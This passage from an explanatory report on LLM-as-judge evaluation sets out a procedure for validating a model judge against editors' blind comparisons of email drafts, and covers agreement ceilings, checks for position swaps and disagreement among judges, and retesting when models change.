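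In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem's maximum. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, they came close to a factor of two for some systems but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they were often much smaller, and exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

A judge can further reduce the number of human judgements needed when judging a text is much easier than writing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit on this reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. That accuracy is more plausible for a rule such as "accept the blame" than for "warm but not chummy", where the judge has to predict the editors' reactions. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no also helps a little.

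### A procedure for "warm but not chummy"

Suppose Fernhill wants a model judge to choose between drafts according to this part of its guide. It first has to name the target, which determines who provides the verdicts. Here the target is the editors' approval.

It then needs blind comparisons. Three editors could each compare the same 150 pairs, more than the usual 100 because there are only two drafts to choose between. At a minute per pair, this would take seven and a half hours of work in total. The pairs should resemble the ones the judge will face, including close ones. The editors shouldn't know who or what wrote each draft, or what the judge and the other editors chose, and each should see the drafts in random order. They should also be told to choose a third option when they would be happy to send either draft. Fernhill should keep these independent verdicts even if the editors later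 talk them over, since discussion alone did not raise agreement among the researchers in Anthropic's *TASTE*.

The next step is to measure how well the editors agree, which gives the human ceiling. If their alpha is below 0.2, Fernhill should not test a judge until it has added examples of "chummy" to the guide or decided whose taste to follow.

If the editors agree well enough, Fernhill can test the judge on this criterion separately from the others, using pairs that were not used to write or improve the judge's prompt. If the judge fails, Fernhill can use the labels to adjust the weight given to each quality, as Cao and colleagues did, but will need new labels to test the revised version. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* looks for ways to limit the number of labels these checks need and to choose which items people should label.

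Even when a judge passes, people should still decide at least the pairs on which its choice changes when the drafts swap places, and those on which several judges disagree. This catches many mistakes but can take a lot of work. In Kohli's main dataset of 1,000 items, the panel of nine judges was wrong on 280. If people had judged the 681 items on which the judges disagreed, they would have corrected 251 of those errors. On the other 29, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. Fernhill's editors should therefore also check a random sample of the emails on which the judges agree.

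If Fernhill is also comparing two writing systems, the result should include the editors' verdicts on the difficult pairs. Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving those pairs out could bias the comparison, because one system may produce more of them.

Finally, Fernhill has to repeat the test when a model changes. If only the judge changes, Fernhill can reuse the pairs its editors have already labelled. If the model that writes the emails changes, the editors have to compare some of the new model's drafts. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how well specially trained judges perform over time.
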